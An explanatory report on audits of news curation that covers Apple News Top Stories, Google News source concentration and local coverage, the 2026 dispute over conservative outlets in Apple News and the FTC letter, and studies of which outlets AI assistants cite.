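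According to MacTech's *Report the influence of Apple News will grow as AI usage increases* (2026), the research company Enders Analysis estimates that national newspapers account for 55 percent of the time people in Britain spend on Apple News. Enders also found that papers such as The Times and The Daily Telegraph appear more often in Top Stories and get most of the attention. These figures don't measure how much of that attention comes from placement in Top Stories, since readers might have sought out well-known papers anyway. Enders Analysis' *Apple News* (2026) describes the data publishers receive as limited, so they can't easily find out either.

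The other gap was the pool of candidate stories. On April 23, 2019, a federal judge in Oregon blocked a rule against abortion referrals at taxpayer-funded clinics. The next morning, Apple News featured a report by The Hill, a national outlet. The Oregonian had published the story first, and The Hill's article linked to it. But the Oregonian's version was not in Apple News Format, so the editors could not have chosen it.

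An earlier study of the British app had the same problem. For CJR's *Apple News UK editors rely on six outlets* (2018), Pete Brown of Columbia University's Tow Center recorded the screen of one iPhone twice a day for three separate fortnights and entered 1,031 Top Stories into a spreadsheet by hand. Six publishers supplied 77 percent of them. The Guardian and the Mirror never appeared, although Apple's British editors had often promoted both on Twitter before the two papers stopped using Apple's format. This suggests that they were missing because they had stopped using the format, not because the editors objected to their journalism. This history is better evidence of the cause than the story lists, but it covers only two outlets. To find out how much of the American editors' neglect of local news has the same cause, an auditor would need to know which local papers used the format in 2019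 and how many stories they supplied.

### Towards an audit standard

Bandy and Diakopoulos proposed their framework as a starting point for a standard for auditing news curation systems. The studies of Apple News show why a standard would be useful. Brown found that three outlets supplied more than half of Top Stories in Britain, compared with 23.7 percent in the American study. Some of that gap may be real, since Britain has fewer large news organisations. But Brown recorded the stories only twice a day, so was more likely to catch those that stayed up longer, whereas the American script caught nearly everything. If both studies had measured the refresh rate first and then sampled to match it, readers could compare the two percentages directly.

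A standard would also require auditors to repeat the mechanism tests whenever the app changes. The 2019 results are too old to rely on. Apple says in a March 2026 privacy notice that the app may use a reader's approximate location, with permission, to provide local news. Top Stories still "appear the same for everyone", according to Apple's support pages, so one phone should be enough to audit that list.

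It is less clear how Trending Stories are chosen. At the time of the audit, Apple's *View news stories chosen just for you on iPhone* described them as stories "popular with other News readers", but AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) says Apple's editors curate the section. If that is right, an auditor who compares the two lists today is no longer comparing editors' choices with an algorithm's.

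An auditor can easily test whether Apple treats Trending Stories as curated by its editors. Apple's *Block and unblock channels and topics in News on Mac* explains that blocking an outlet has no effect in Top Stories or other groups that the editors curate, while elsewhere the outlet's headlines turn grey. The auditor can therefore block an outlet that often appears in Trending Stories and wait for its next story there. If the headline looks normal, Apple is treating the section as the editors' work.

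## What have audits of news aggregators, news search and recommenders found?

Most audits of news search have studied only Google, as *Novelty in news search* (2022) points out. These audits have generally found that different users get much the same stories and that a few national outlets supply a large share of them, as in Apple News. Researchers disagree about how Google News treats local papers and why Google's results lean left.

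### Personalisation

Many of these audits tested for "filter bubbles", in which a service learns a user's politics and then shows only news that fits. In 2018, Haim, Graefe and Brosius published an early test of Google News in Germany that used artificial accounts with different personas. Bandy and Diakopoulos report that the test found only "minor effects" on news diversity, whether users stated their preferences or Google inferred them from online behaviour.

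In *What Kind of News Gatekeepers Do We Want Machines to Be?*, Nechushtai and Lewis (2018) recruited 168 people to search Google News from their own accounts during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants searched for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and reported the first five stories for each. People with different politics and in different places got very similar news.

In a larger audit in May 2019, Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023, *More of the Same?*) paid 1,598 Americans to sign in to Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, search for one assigned term ("immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime"), and paste in the top three links. They called results highly homogeneous if every group of users shared at least three of its four most-seen sources. All five platforms met that standard across liberals, moderates and conservatives.

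The standard is lenient because it ignores how often each group saw a source. In Google News searches for "immigration", 93.8 percent of liberals got a New York Times link, against 85.2 percent of conservatives. But conservatives made up only 14.5 percent of the whole sample, which suggests that only about 60 of them searched for that term, so the gap could be due to chance. Location mattered slightly more than politics. Its effect was clearest in Google's ordinary search, where "state Republicans" returned the website of the party in the user's own state.

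Later reviews agree. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) concludes that the concentration on popular outlets persists whatever the user's identity or settings. In *Polarisation via Search?* (2024), Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues describe the fear of filter bubbles in search as debunked. That verdict fits the top few results of a search, but it doesn't necessarily extend to social feeds, which choose posts without a query. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, cites two studies of Facebook's News Feed that also failed to find echo chambers, but the 2019 audit tested only Facebook's search box.

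A feature called "preferred sources" now lets users choose outlets to appear more prominently in Top Stories, the box of news links on Google's results page, according to Straight Arrow News' *Google allows users to filter news sources in personalized feed feature*. An auditor who finds that two people get different Top Stories links must therefore check whether they chose different outlets.

The wording of a search can also change which outlets people see, even without personalisation. In *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2026) searched for 57 contentious topics on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News in September 2024. They searched for each topic on its own, then with Biden's name added, and then with Trump's name instead. Adding Trump's name moved the results towards left-leaning outlets on all three services.

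### Source concentration

In Nechushtai and Lewis's 2016 data, five outlets supplied 49 percent of the 1,653 recommended stories, and three supplied 35 percent. But the participants searched only for two presidential candidates, whom large national newsrooms cover constantly.

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, used a much wider range of searches. Each day from October 30 to November 30, 2017, they picked hard-news topics that were trending on Google. A script with no search history then searched for each topic once a minute for 24 hours and saved the three articles visible in the Top Stories box. They counted each appearance of a link as an "impression," so articles that stayed up longer counted for more.

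The 188 different queries produced 927,494 impressions from 678 outlets. CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post together received 23.0 percent of them, and the top 20 outlets received 52.1 percent. The impressions came from only 6,302 links, an average of 147 each, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

The biggest outlets received so many impressions partly because they covered so many subjects. CNN appeared for 106 of the 188 queries, while 313 outlets, many of them local, appeared for just one. The average query returned results from 19 outlets, but sometimes a couple of them received most of the impressions. For "Rex Tillerson", the secretary of state Trump was rumoured to be about to replace, 38 outlets appeared, but the New York Times and CNN received 75.2 percent of the impressions.

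Trielli and Diakopoulos also calculated a Gini index for each query, using only the outlets that appeared. Five queries scored 0, which means perfect equality. In four of them, the same three outlets filled the box all day. The fifth, "united nations", scored 0 even though its only source was the United Nations' own website.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* reports that Lurie and Mustafaraj suggested Google uses the third position in Top Stories to try out less familiar publishers. But a later and larger audit, of 221,863 Google results, still found a preference for popular and often national outlets.

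The outlets that benefit vary by service. Poudel and Weninger found that Google News favoured NPR, CNN and the Guardian, while Bing News strongly favoured MSN, which has the same owner as Bing. In the 2019 audit by Nechushtai and colleagues, national television networks led on YouTube, and individual journalists with large followings did well on Twitter. Most of the top results on Facebook, Twitter and Google's ordinary search did not come from news organisations. An audit that counted only news outlets would miss how much space those platforms gave to Facebook groups, government agencies and Wikipedia.

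### Local news

Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2020), in *Auditing local news presence on Google News*, searched for 32 topics in every US county and collected 12.29 million results. Half the topics were local, such as "mayor" and "school board", and half were of general interest, such as "abortion" and "Syria". For each search, they set the browser's location to the county and added "near" and the county's name to the query. National outlets dominated the results unless the topic was local.

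The researchers made a stronger claim in an article for general readers, *How Google is hurting local news* (Lelkes, Fischer and Jaidka, 2020). They wrote that Google News put far more national outlets at the top "even for local queries". Their example was a search for "early voting" on October 26, 2020, shortly before the presidential election. Many people who typed it presumably wanted the rules where they lived, but only 20 percent of the top ten results came from local outlets.

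Evan Magnusson, an economist at Google writing in a personal capacity, disputed the stronger claim. In *Local news in Google News*, Magnusson (2021) estimated from the researchers' chart that local outlets supplied at least half of the first five results for every local topic except weather, which fell just short. For half of the local topics, they supplied at least three quarters. Magnusson read these values off the chart because the published code and data did not reproduce it. The critique later appeared in Nature Human Behaviour, which had published the audit, with a reply from Fischer and colleagues.

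If Magnusson's readings are right, the claim about local queries was wrong for nearly all the local topics in the audit. The finding about general topics still holds. In the researchers' statistical model, switching from a local topic to a general one lowered the chance that a result came from a local or regional outlet by about 63 percentage points. Magnusson responds that a reader who searches for Syria probably doesn't want the county paper. That is reasonable for Syria but less so for "taxes" or "election", which were also on the general list.

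Magnusson also recalculated the Gini index. Fischer and colleagues had pooled the results for all counties, so the Sacramento Bee counted as neglected when Google left it out of results about the weather in Boston. Magnusson instead calculated the index for each county and averaged the values.

| Searches | All counties pooled (Fischer and colleagues) | Average of counties (Magnusson) |
|---|---|---|
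| All 32 topics | 0.825 | 0.69 |
| Local topics | 0.668 | 0.289 |
| General topics | 0.807 | 0.456 |
| "Mayor" only | 0.560 | 0.109 |

The correction is justified, but the lower figures aren't evidence that local outlets did well. Magnusson also counted only the outlets that appeared, so a county would score 0 if ten national outlets each supplied a tenth of its results. The share of local outlets in the first five results is a much better measure, because it distinguishes local outlets from national ones.

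Neither side knows how often people search for local topics, so neither can say what share of the news people find through Google is local. Ordinary users may also get fewer local results than the audit did, since few people type "near" and a county's name when they look for news.

Later evidence is more limited, but it shows the same pattern for big national stories. Nechushtai and colleagues found that all five platforms in their audit rarely gave local outlets a prominent place, even for "crime". Tobitt (2025) reported in *Google appears to prioritise global newsbrands over local ones for breaking news* that Google's results favoured international brands over the Manchester Evening News after a deadly attack on a Manchester synagogue in October 2025. The pattern differs for small places in the news. In Trielli and Diakopoulos's audit, only local outlets appeared for "sammamish", a city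 in Washington state where a crime had just occurred.

*Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites figures showing that domestic sources made up 88.9 percent of the Google News home page in Brazil, 78.3 percent in Mexico and 63 percent in Colombia. A national daily in Bogotá counts as domestic in these figures, so the percentages could be high even if every regional paper were missing.

### Recommenders on publishers' own sites

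Publishers also run recommenders on their own sites. Some suggest articles that readers with similar habits have opened, and others suggest articles similar to those the reader has opened. In *I must have clicked on something*, Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues (2025) note that publishers combine these methods with simpler rules about which articles are eligible. These rules can therefore exclude a story before personalised ranking begins.

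Audits of recommenders have found small effects in different directions. Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues cite studies that found a slight fall in exposure diversity, the range of news that reaches readers, including an audit by Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg of a Danish news recommender during the 2022 general election. They also cite a 2018 study by Möller and colleagues that found an increase. They suggest that the effects depend on the type of outlet, readers' habits and how the publisher sets up the system.

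A slight fall could still matter during a campaign if most of the lost stories were about one party or issue. To check this, an auditor would have to compare the topics of the recommended articles with those of all the articles on the site. The full set of articles is much easier to obtain for a single publisher's site than for Google, because the publisher holds all of them.

### Ranking or supply?

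Several audits have found that Google's news results lean modestly to the left. In Trielli and Diakopoulos's data, left-leaning outlets got 62.4 percent of impressions and right-leaning outlets got 11.3 percent, while the rest went to outlets without a rating. The ratings were based on links shared by 10.1 million American Facebook users, so "left-leaning" means that liberals shared an outlet's articles more than conservatives did, regardless of the articles' content.

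Google's ranking may favour left-leaning outlets, or these outlets may publish more. Google does not disclose how it combines relevance, recency and other factors (*A computational analysis of human rights discourse in news media*), so auditors have to compare its results with an outside estimate of supply. Trielli and Diakopoulos ran their queries through GDELT, an archive of online news, for the same period. GDELT held 2.2 times as many articles from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones, compared with 3.2 times as many in Top Stories.

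Most of the leftward tilt was therefore already in the supply of articles, and Google's selection added to it. By the selection ratio, a left-leaning article was about 1.4 times as likely to appear as a right-leaning one. That estimate is shaky because 84 percent of the GDELT articles came from unrated outlets, whose politics could shift the baseline in either direction.

A preference for large outlets could also produce the extra tilt without any rule about politics. Of the ten sites with the most impressions, only Fox News leaned right, so a formula that rewarded size or reputation would also have raised the left's share. Favoring recent articles may have a similar effect. Articles less than a day old received 83.5 percent of impressions, which helps newsrooms with enough staff to publish around the clock. Magnusson similarly argues that CNN has an advantage over local papers because it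 has more journalists and covers more topics, so more of its articles can appear.

In the Manchester case, readers struggled to find the Manchester Evening News's coverage through Google, even though the paper had fresh reporting and 28 people working on the story, eight of them on the ground. A lack of staff does not easily explain this, though it is only one event.

Fischer and colleagues offer broader evidence against the supply explanation. They found the number of local outlets in a county made no difference to the chance of seeing a local outlet in the results. National outlets also kept their advantage after the researchers controlled for publication date, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Google News Prioritizes National Media over Local*. But the number of outlets is a poor measure of how many articles they publish. And if people in counties with no local outlet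 were as likely to see one as people elsewhere, some of the "local" outlets in the results must have been from other places. The test therefore can't show whether Google neglected a county's own paper.

Comparing search engines provides another check, because they can all draw on the same day's news. Poudel and Weninger sent each query to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo at the same time, and Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning sources than Google. The amount of news on the web cannot explain that difference, but the services may index different publishers, so it could arise before ranking. The comparison also doesn't show which of the three, if any, is skewed.

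The effect of Trump's name is easier to explain by the supply of articles. When the researchers added his name to queries, the results from all three services moved left, as one would expect if left-leaning outlets write more about a politician they oppose. Poudel and Weninger also consider whether the services try to balance the slant of the query.

The Economist's *Seek and you shall find* found skews to both left and right when it compared Google's results with a model of how many links each outlet should get. The New York Times got more links than the model predicted for "Trump", and Fox News got far more for "crime", which a uniform preference for left-leaning outlets would not explain. The Economist inferred that Google mainly favours viral articles, whichever side publishes them.

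The skew can also change over time. Nechushtai and colleagues note that Fox News hardly appeared in the 2016 audit of Google News but was among the top results there in 2019, when it also came up nearly as often as the New York Times across all five platforms. Google may have changed its ranking, or Fox may have changed what it published. The search terms also changed, from two candidates' names to a list that included "crime" and "immigration".

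Ratings of individual articles could help to separate these explanations. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the slant of about a million articles that some 100 leading US outlets published online in 2019. With such ratings, an auditor could compare the articles Google selected from an outlet with the outlet's other articles on the same topic and day. If Google consistently selected the more left-leaning ones, the outlet's size and reputation could not be the reason.

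## What did the 2026 count of conservative outlets in Apple News prove?

In February 2026, a count of stories in Apple News drew the US government into the argument over political lean. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative watchdog group, had logged the app's top 20 stories each morning in January. Of the 620 stories, it counted 440 from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones. According to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, the Washington Post had 72 stories, the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal had 54 each, and Fox News and the New York Post had none.

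On February 11, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. He warned that favouring or suppressing articles for their political viewpoint might break the law, and urged Cook to check Apple's curation against its terms of service. According to TheWrap's *FTC Accuses Apple News of Promoting 'Left-Wing News Outlets'*, the letter relied on "multiple studies". These all came from MRC; Gilman (2026), in *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, found that Ferguson cited two MRC posts and a New York Post article that summarised MRC's findings.

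Others exaggerated the count when they repeated it. The White House said 620 stories came from left-leaning organisations, but that figure includes 180 that MRC had not counted as left-leaning. The Washington Times (2026) reported 562 left-leaning articles for February, although MRC logged only 560 stories that month and counted 400 of them as left-leaning.

### After the letter

MRC's February recount found eight stories from right-leaning outlets among 560, or 1.4 percent, which MRC reported as 2 percent. The first appeared on February 13, two days after the letter, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published on MRC's own site. Seven of the eight were from Fox News, and MRC apparently counted one of them twice because it stayed up for two mornings. The left-leaning share was 71 percent in both months, so the new stories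 did not displace left-leaning ones overall.

MRC concluded that Apple had "blinked". The timing fits that conclusion, since MRC had found no right-leaning story on the previous 99 mornings, but any effect was small and did not last. In September MRC found only three such stories. Fox News' *Apple News 'even more politically lopsided' under new CEO John Ternus* (2026) links that figure to Apple's change of chief executive on September 1. The left-leaning share rose from 65 percent in August to 67 percent in September, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of about 600 stories.

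Apple did not answer the letter, but a spokesperson responded to the count by saying that the app carries more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News and the New York Post, and that users can follow or block outlets. Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published a letter asking Apple to provide its own data on the political mix of featured stories by March 4. Cornelio (2026) reports in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* that MRC asked the FTC for a formal investigation in March and urged Ferguson on November 30 to investigate further. The February letter had not announced a formal investigation, according to the R Street Institute's *The Federal Trade Commission Should Not Be the Ideological Speech Police*.

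Also on November 30, Apple named 25 news partners for its Siri assistant, including the right-wing channel Newsmax. *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning* (Shalev, 2026) links Newsmax's inclusion to the letter, but the announcement came nine months later, so it is weak evidence that the letter caused the choice.

### Could the zero be chance?

The count found no stories from right-leaning outlets among 620 in January, which by the 3/n rule puts their long-run share below about 0.5 percent. If their share had been 2 percent, about 12 stories should have appeared, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in 200,000.

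Stories on the same morning's list are not independent, so a more cautious auditor would count mornings instead of stories. January's 31 mornings show only that right-leaning outlets normally appeared on fewer than about 9 percent of mornings, but the full run of 99 lowers that limit to 3 percent. If such outlets had normally appeared one morning in ten, the chance of 99 mornings in a row without one would have been about one in 34,000.

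Sampling luck is therefore not a plausible explanation. Right-leaning outlets were also scarce in MRC's later full-year count, *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026), supplying 81 of the 6,849 stories from outlets with a political rating, or 1.2 percent. They supplied 3.8 percent of the equivalent stories in Google News, so Apple's share was unusually low even compared with a rival that MRC also accuses of bias.

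AllSides, the company whose outlet ratings MRC uses, had found much the same before the dispute began. It collected 82 Top Stories over two weeks in October 2025 and found none from the right. *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) reports that 54 percent came from the left and 35 percent from the centre, while AllSides had not rated the rest. A sample of 82 stories is too small to rule out a true right-leaning share of 3 percent, so this result adds to MRC's larger count but could not replace it.

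### What MRC sampled

MRC checked the app once a day, at about 10 a.m. Eastern time until January 12 and at about 8:30 a.m. after that, so it could have missed right-leaning stories that appeared later. While writing about the dispute, AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, found a Fox News story from about 5 p.m. in the featured section. It also says that Apple's editors shared right-leaning outlets in Top Stories during January, but it gives no count. Ferguson went further than the evidence when he wrote in his letter that Apple News had not featured "a single article" from an American conservative-leaning source, because MRC had not checked the app in the afternoons or evenings.

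In a spot check on March 22, Gilman found Fox News in Top Stories, alongside Reuters, Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. The check came more than a month after the letter, so it is not evidence of what Top Stories carried in January. Hourly records from January would settle the question, but nobody can create them afterwards.

It is also unclear which part of the app MRC counted. AllSides found about six Top Stories a day and about six more in Trending Stories, while MRC logged 20. MRC's method note for February refers only to the "top 20 stories featured on Apple News", so some of the 20 may have come from other sections. The section matters because Tani (2026), in *Apple News' political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects that the app shows each user different content. This objection fails for Top Stories, which are the same for everyone, but it could apply to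 the rest of MRC's 20 if they came from a personalised section.

Editors still choose the Top Stories, and apparently Trending Stories too. MRC blames the editors, and its president, David Bozell, points out that the app's editor-in-chief, Lauren Kern, used to work at The New York Times Magazine. Kern's career is not evidence of how the team picks stories, but Bozell is probably right that people made most of these choices. The count is therefore mainly evidence about editorial judgement and does not prove that an algorithm is biased.

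### Which outlets could the editors have chosen?

The Media Research Center (MRC) counted what appeared in Apple News without establishing what was available to select. According to AppleInsider, the outlets MRC looked for included Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit, which do not publish in Apple News, so their absence is not evidence of how Apple News selects stories.

Fox News and the New York Post are different because Apple lists both among its publications. The editors began to feature Fox News two days after the letter, so a technical barrier probably didn't keep it out in January. The omission of Fox News, at least, probably happened at the selection stage.

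The facts about other outlets are disputed. Tani names The Daily Wire, National Review and The Free Press as conservative partners of Apple News, but Bozell told The Washington Times that Apple doesn't have The Daily Wire. Bozell may have meant the paid subscription package, not the free app. Anyone with an iPhone could check whether the app has The Daily Wire by searching for its channel.

Apple also influences which outlets are available. NewsBusters' *'Deceptive Trade'?* (2026) reports that when MRC applied to add two of its own publications, Apple replied that it was "no longer accepting unsolicited applications". In Britain, the Daily Mail complained to regulators in September 2025 that Apple had arbitrarily blocked it from the app several times since 2022. Tani reports that Apple then reversed the decision. An auditor who limits the reference set to outlets already in the app would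 miss such exclusions.

MRC later used an outside reference set for NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026). It took the 50 most-visited US news websites, as listed by the trade publication Press Gazette, and checked how many were among the outlets that the big news apps promoted most. This is better than having no reference set, but the two lists are not independent. Bozell himself says that the apps send older news organisations millions of visits, so an outlet may rank high partly because the apps promote it. Traffic is also a poor measure of how many suitable stories an outlet publishes.

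MRC has also counted missing stories about particular politicians. According to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, MRC claimed that Apple News and Google News kept more than 100 critical stories about El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, out of their top feeds. These feeds are short, so they leave out nearly all stories about almost any candidate. To show favouritism, MRC would also have to count the favourable stories about El-Sayed that the apps left out, and compare the rates at which the apps selected critical and favourable stories.

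Even a good reference set would not show why the editors passed over certain outlets. Apple says its editors vet stories for quality and accuracy. In *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (Moon, 2026), MRC examined whether the apps tend to feature outlets that two other rating firms consider highly reliable, and treated the match as further evidence of bias. But editors who cared only about reliability, and judged it as those firms do, would produce the same match. Comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with similar reliability scores would be more informative.

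### Outlet ratings as measuring instruments

MRC used AllSides' ratings of the outlets, so it could not choose labels to suit its argument. AllSides rates outlets as left, lean left, centre, lean right or right. In its blind surveys, people judge an outlet's content without knowing where it came from, and AllSides adjusts the results to reflect the country's political mix. A panel with members from the left, centre and right also reviews outlets and agrees on a rating. For some outlets, a single reviewer gives an initial rating, in which AllSides has low confidence.

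AllSides' ratings aim to reflect the average judgement of Americans. They measure how far an outlet's politics seem to be from the middle of public opinion, and AllSides says they don't measure accuracy. Ratings can also change. AllSides moved The Guardian from lean left to left in 2024. MRC combines the lean-left and left categories, which hides how moderate most of these outlets' ratings are. In AllSides' own sample of Top Stories, 49 percent came from lean-left outlets and only 5 percent from left ones.

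An outlet rating also applies to every article, whatever its subject. The AllSides sample includes a CBS News report on a hurricane, an NBC News report on the Nobel Prize in physics and an obituary of Diane Keaton in Variety, and all three count as lean left. It also includes a storm report from Fox Weather, but AllSides has not rated that outlet, so the political totals do not show that a Fox service appeared in the editors' list that fortnight.

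Unrated outlets also complicate MRC's January figures. The 620 stories included 30 from The Athletic, a sports site that AllSides listed as unrated in October, and 27 items that Apple produced. If MRC put all 57 among the 180 "centrist" stories, only 123 of those came from outlets rated centre. That would fit the February figures, which imply 122 centrist stories and 30 unrated ones.

The Wall Street Journal's label is the most disputed. AllSides rates its news reporting as centre, but Tani calls the centrist label senseless because the paper's opinion pages clearly lean right. MRC also counts the Associated Press and NPR as left-leaning, though many readers would call both neutral. The table shows how changing these labels affects the January count.

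| Labels used | Left-leaning stories | Right-leaning stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRC's labels | 440 | 0 | None |
| Wall Street Journal moved to the right | 440 | 54 | 8 to 1 |
| Associated Press and NPR also moved to the centre | 361 | 54 | 7 to 1 |

The count of zero thus depends on how one newspaper is classified, but even labels chosen to favour Apple leave about seven left-leaning stories for each right-leaning one. The evidence therefore supports a claim of "far fewer" right-leaning stories much better than a claim of "none".

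Auditors can also compare results from a second rater. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assigns its own ratings, reviewed 100 Apple News articles and found that 68 percent came from left-leaning sources and 12 percent from right-leaning ones. AllSides found a skew in the same direction, but a much lower share from the right. These figures don't show how much the two raters disagree, because each used a different sample of articles. To measure that, the auditor should apply both sets of labels to the same saved stories, and report separately any outlet on which the raters differ. Weinzierl and Mastrine list the articles in their sample with their outlets and ratings, so auditors can do this for that sample.

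The second rater must also measure political lean, as AllSides does. NewsGuard employs journalists to score websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. Its scores can help test whether Apple favours reliable outlets, but they cannot confirm that an outlet leans left. The audience-based ratings in Trielli and Diakopoulos's audit of Google cannot simply replace AllSides ratings either, because an outlet with neutral reporting and a liberal readership could be rated centrist by AllSides and left-leaning by the audience-based method.

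### Deception or editorial freedom?

Ferguson accepts that the FTC is "not the speech police" and cannot tell Apple which stories to run. The letter's legal theory concerns consumer deception. According to the FTC's press release, political curation could be illegal if it conflicts with Apple's terms of service, departs so far from consumers' reasonable expectations that Apple must disclose it, or causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

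The theory is strongest on disclosure. Readers cannot see the stories that editors rejected, so they could use the app for years without discovering a political filter. If Apple applied one while letting readers believe it chose stories on merit, they would lack a fact that might lead them to choose another app. The FTC could require Apple to disclose the filter without dictating its choice of stories. Ferguson argues that the First Amendment's protection of speech has never covered material misrepresentations to consumers.

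MRC's count supplies little of the evidence the FTC would need for a case against Apple. The FTC would have to show that the editors chose stories because of political viewpoint, and the count shows only what they chose. The FTC would also have to identify a promise that Apple broke or prove what users expect. Gilman finds no assurance of political neutrality in Apple's terms.

Apple's specific statements about the app may be easier to test. When MRC's researchers tried to block the Wall Street Journal, the app warned them that the newspaper's stories would stop appearing "except when selected by the Apple News editors". MRC argues that Apple therefore misled the public by saying users can block publications, but the warning discloses the exception, which weakens the charge. The claim that Apple invited publishers to apply while refusing applications is more promising, though it concerns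 publishers more than readers.

Opponents of the letter argue that choosing stories is the service a news app provides. Gilman, of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites Supreme Court decisions that protect editorial discretion at newspapers and on social media platforms. To find a selection misleadingly unbalanced, the FTC would first have to define balance, and the government would then be judging the news. Gilman accepts that a case could succeed if Apple's practices clearly contradicted specific claims in its marketing, but sees no such contradiction.

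Critics also object to the use of a warning letter because a company may change its selections to avoid an investigation, even if the agency would lose in court. *The New Jawboning* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes this kind of FTC pressure as a form of coercion. MRC's own account of February supports that objection. If Apple added Fox News stories because of the letter, a federal official changed what editors showed readers without having to prove anything.

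## Which outlets, places and languages do AI assistants leave out of the news?

An AI assistant usually cites fewer pages than a search engine lists. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 4.3 links per answer across six assistants, compared with 10.3 on the first results page of Google or Bing.

An assistant can drop a story when it searches, when it selects from the results, or when it writes the answer. The search misses any article that the search engine has not indexed or that the publisher has blocked it from accessing. The answer can also leave out facts or viewpoints from the pages the model read.

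*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of chatbots missing a news report at the search step. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. When the researchers asked about this in Hindi, chatbots instead found English-language pages that gave 10 to 12 percent, and accurately repeated what those pages said.

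Auditors can rarely watch these steps, so most count citations, which are an incomplete record of what the assistant used. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 82 percent of Grok's answers and 38 percent of Gemini's cited no website. An outlet with no citations may still have supplied some of the facts.

Journalists who use assistants for research face the same gaps, and an editor who checks the finished article cannot see which sources the tool left out. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The interviewees worried that personalised news would narrow what audiences see. But when their AI tools missed sources, they mostly treated this as an accuracy problem that better prompts or models would fix.

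### Three assistants against Google News

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared three assistants with Google News. At 8 pm each day from May 15 to May 21, 2025, a script asked each assistant for the ten latest news articles on 24 topics, including the Gaza war, US tariffs and the Polish presidential election. It also searched Google News for the same topics. The researchers then counted the distinct outlets each system showed for each topic.

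| System | Total results | Results per topic | Distinct outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 70 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 36 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 52 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,657 | 69 | 11.1 |

The difference from Google News in the number of outlets is statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Claude but not for Gemini. GPT-4o-mini returned almost as many results as Google News, so it must have repeated outlets more often. Gemini returned only half as many results, which by itself would reduce the number of outlets. Minici and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adding the number of results to their statistical model. However, if that number varied mostly between systems and little between topics, the model could not reliably separate its effect from that of the system. Rarefaction, which compares the number of outlets in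 equally sized random samples of results, would be a better check.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude also showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini showed slightly more left-leaning ones. Earlier audits found that Google's news results lean modestly left, so an assistant to the right of Google News could still be near the centre.

Claude also favoured official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Human Rights Watch. Its sources were slightly less reliable than those of Google News by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but more reliable by a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

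Minici and colleagues repeated the audit with prompts that described the reader, using 16 combinations of age, sex, wealth and political leaning. None changed the findings significantly. They did not test assistants that remember a user's earlier conversations. Newer models have since replaced all three that they audited, so the figures describe the assistants of mid-2025.

### Do assistants use a narrower range of sources?

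Zhang and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to six assistants and two search engines, Google and Bing, in July and August 2025. They found that every assistant spread its citations across websites more evenly than either search engine did, which seems to contradict Minici and colleagues. Of all the websites that appeared, 37 percent appeared only in the assistants' answers.

The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted all kinds of websites, only about 2 percent of which were news outlets, and their largest query categories were entertainment, society and sport. They also pooled thousands of different questions, so an assistant that cites three pages per answer can still cite a huge range of sites overall. Minici and colleagues repeated the same 24 news topics for a week, so an assistant that kept returning to a few outlets had a low count.

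The 37 percent figure also partly reflects the study's design. The study compared six assistants with two search engines, so the assistants had more chances to turn up an unusual website. The researchers also saved only the first page of search results, so a site on Google's second page could count as unique to the assistants.

*Web search in Latin America* counts only news outlets and uses a measure that depends less on the length of each answer. Suppose an auditor picks two answers at random and then one outlet from each. If C is the chance that the two outlets are the same, then:

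effective number of outlets = 1 / C

A system that drew evenly on 100 outlets would have a C of 1 percent and an effective number of 100. For questions in English about events in a single country, all four assistants in the study had a lower effective number than the search engines. For questions in the country's own language, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity still had a lower number than the search engines, but Grok had a higher one. The search engines' effective number was about 42 lower for people searching from inside the country in its own language than for people searching in English from the United States.

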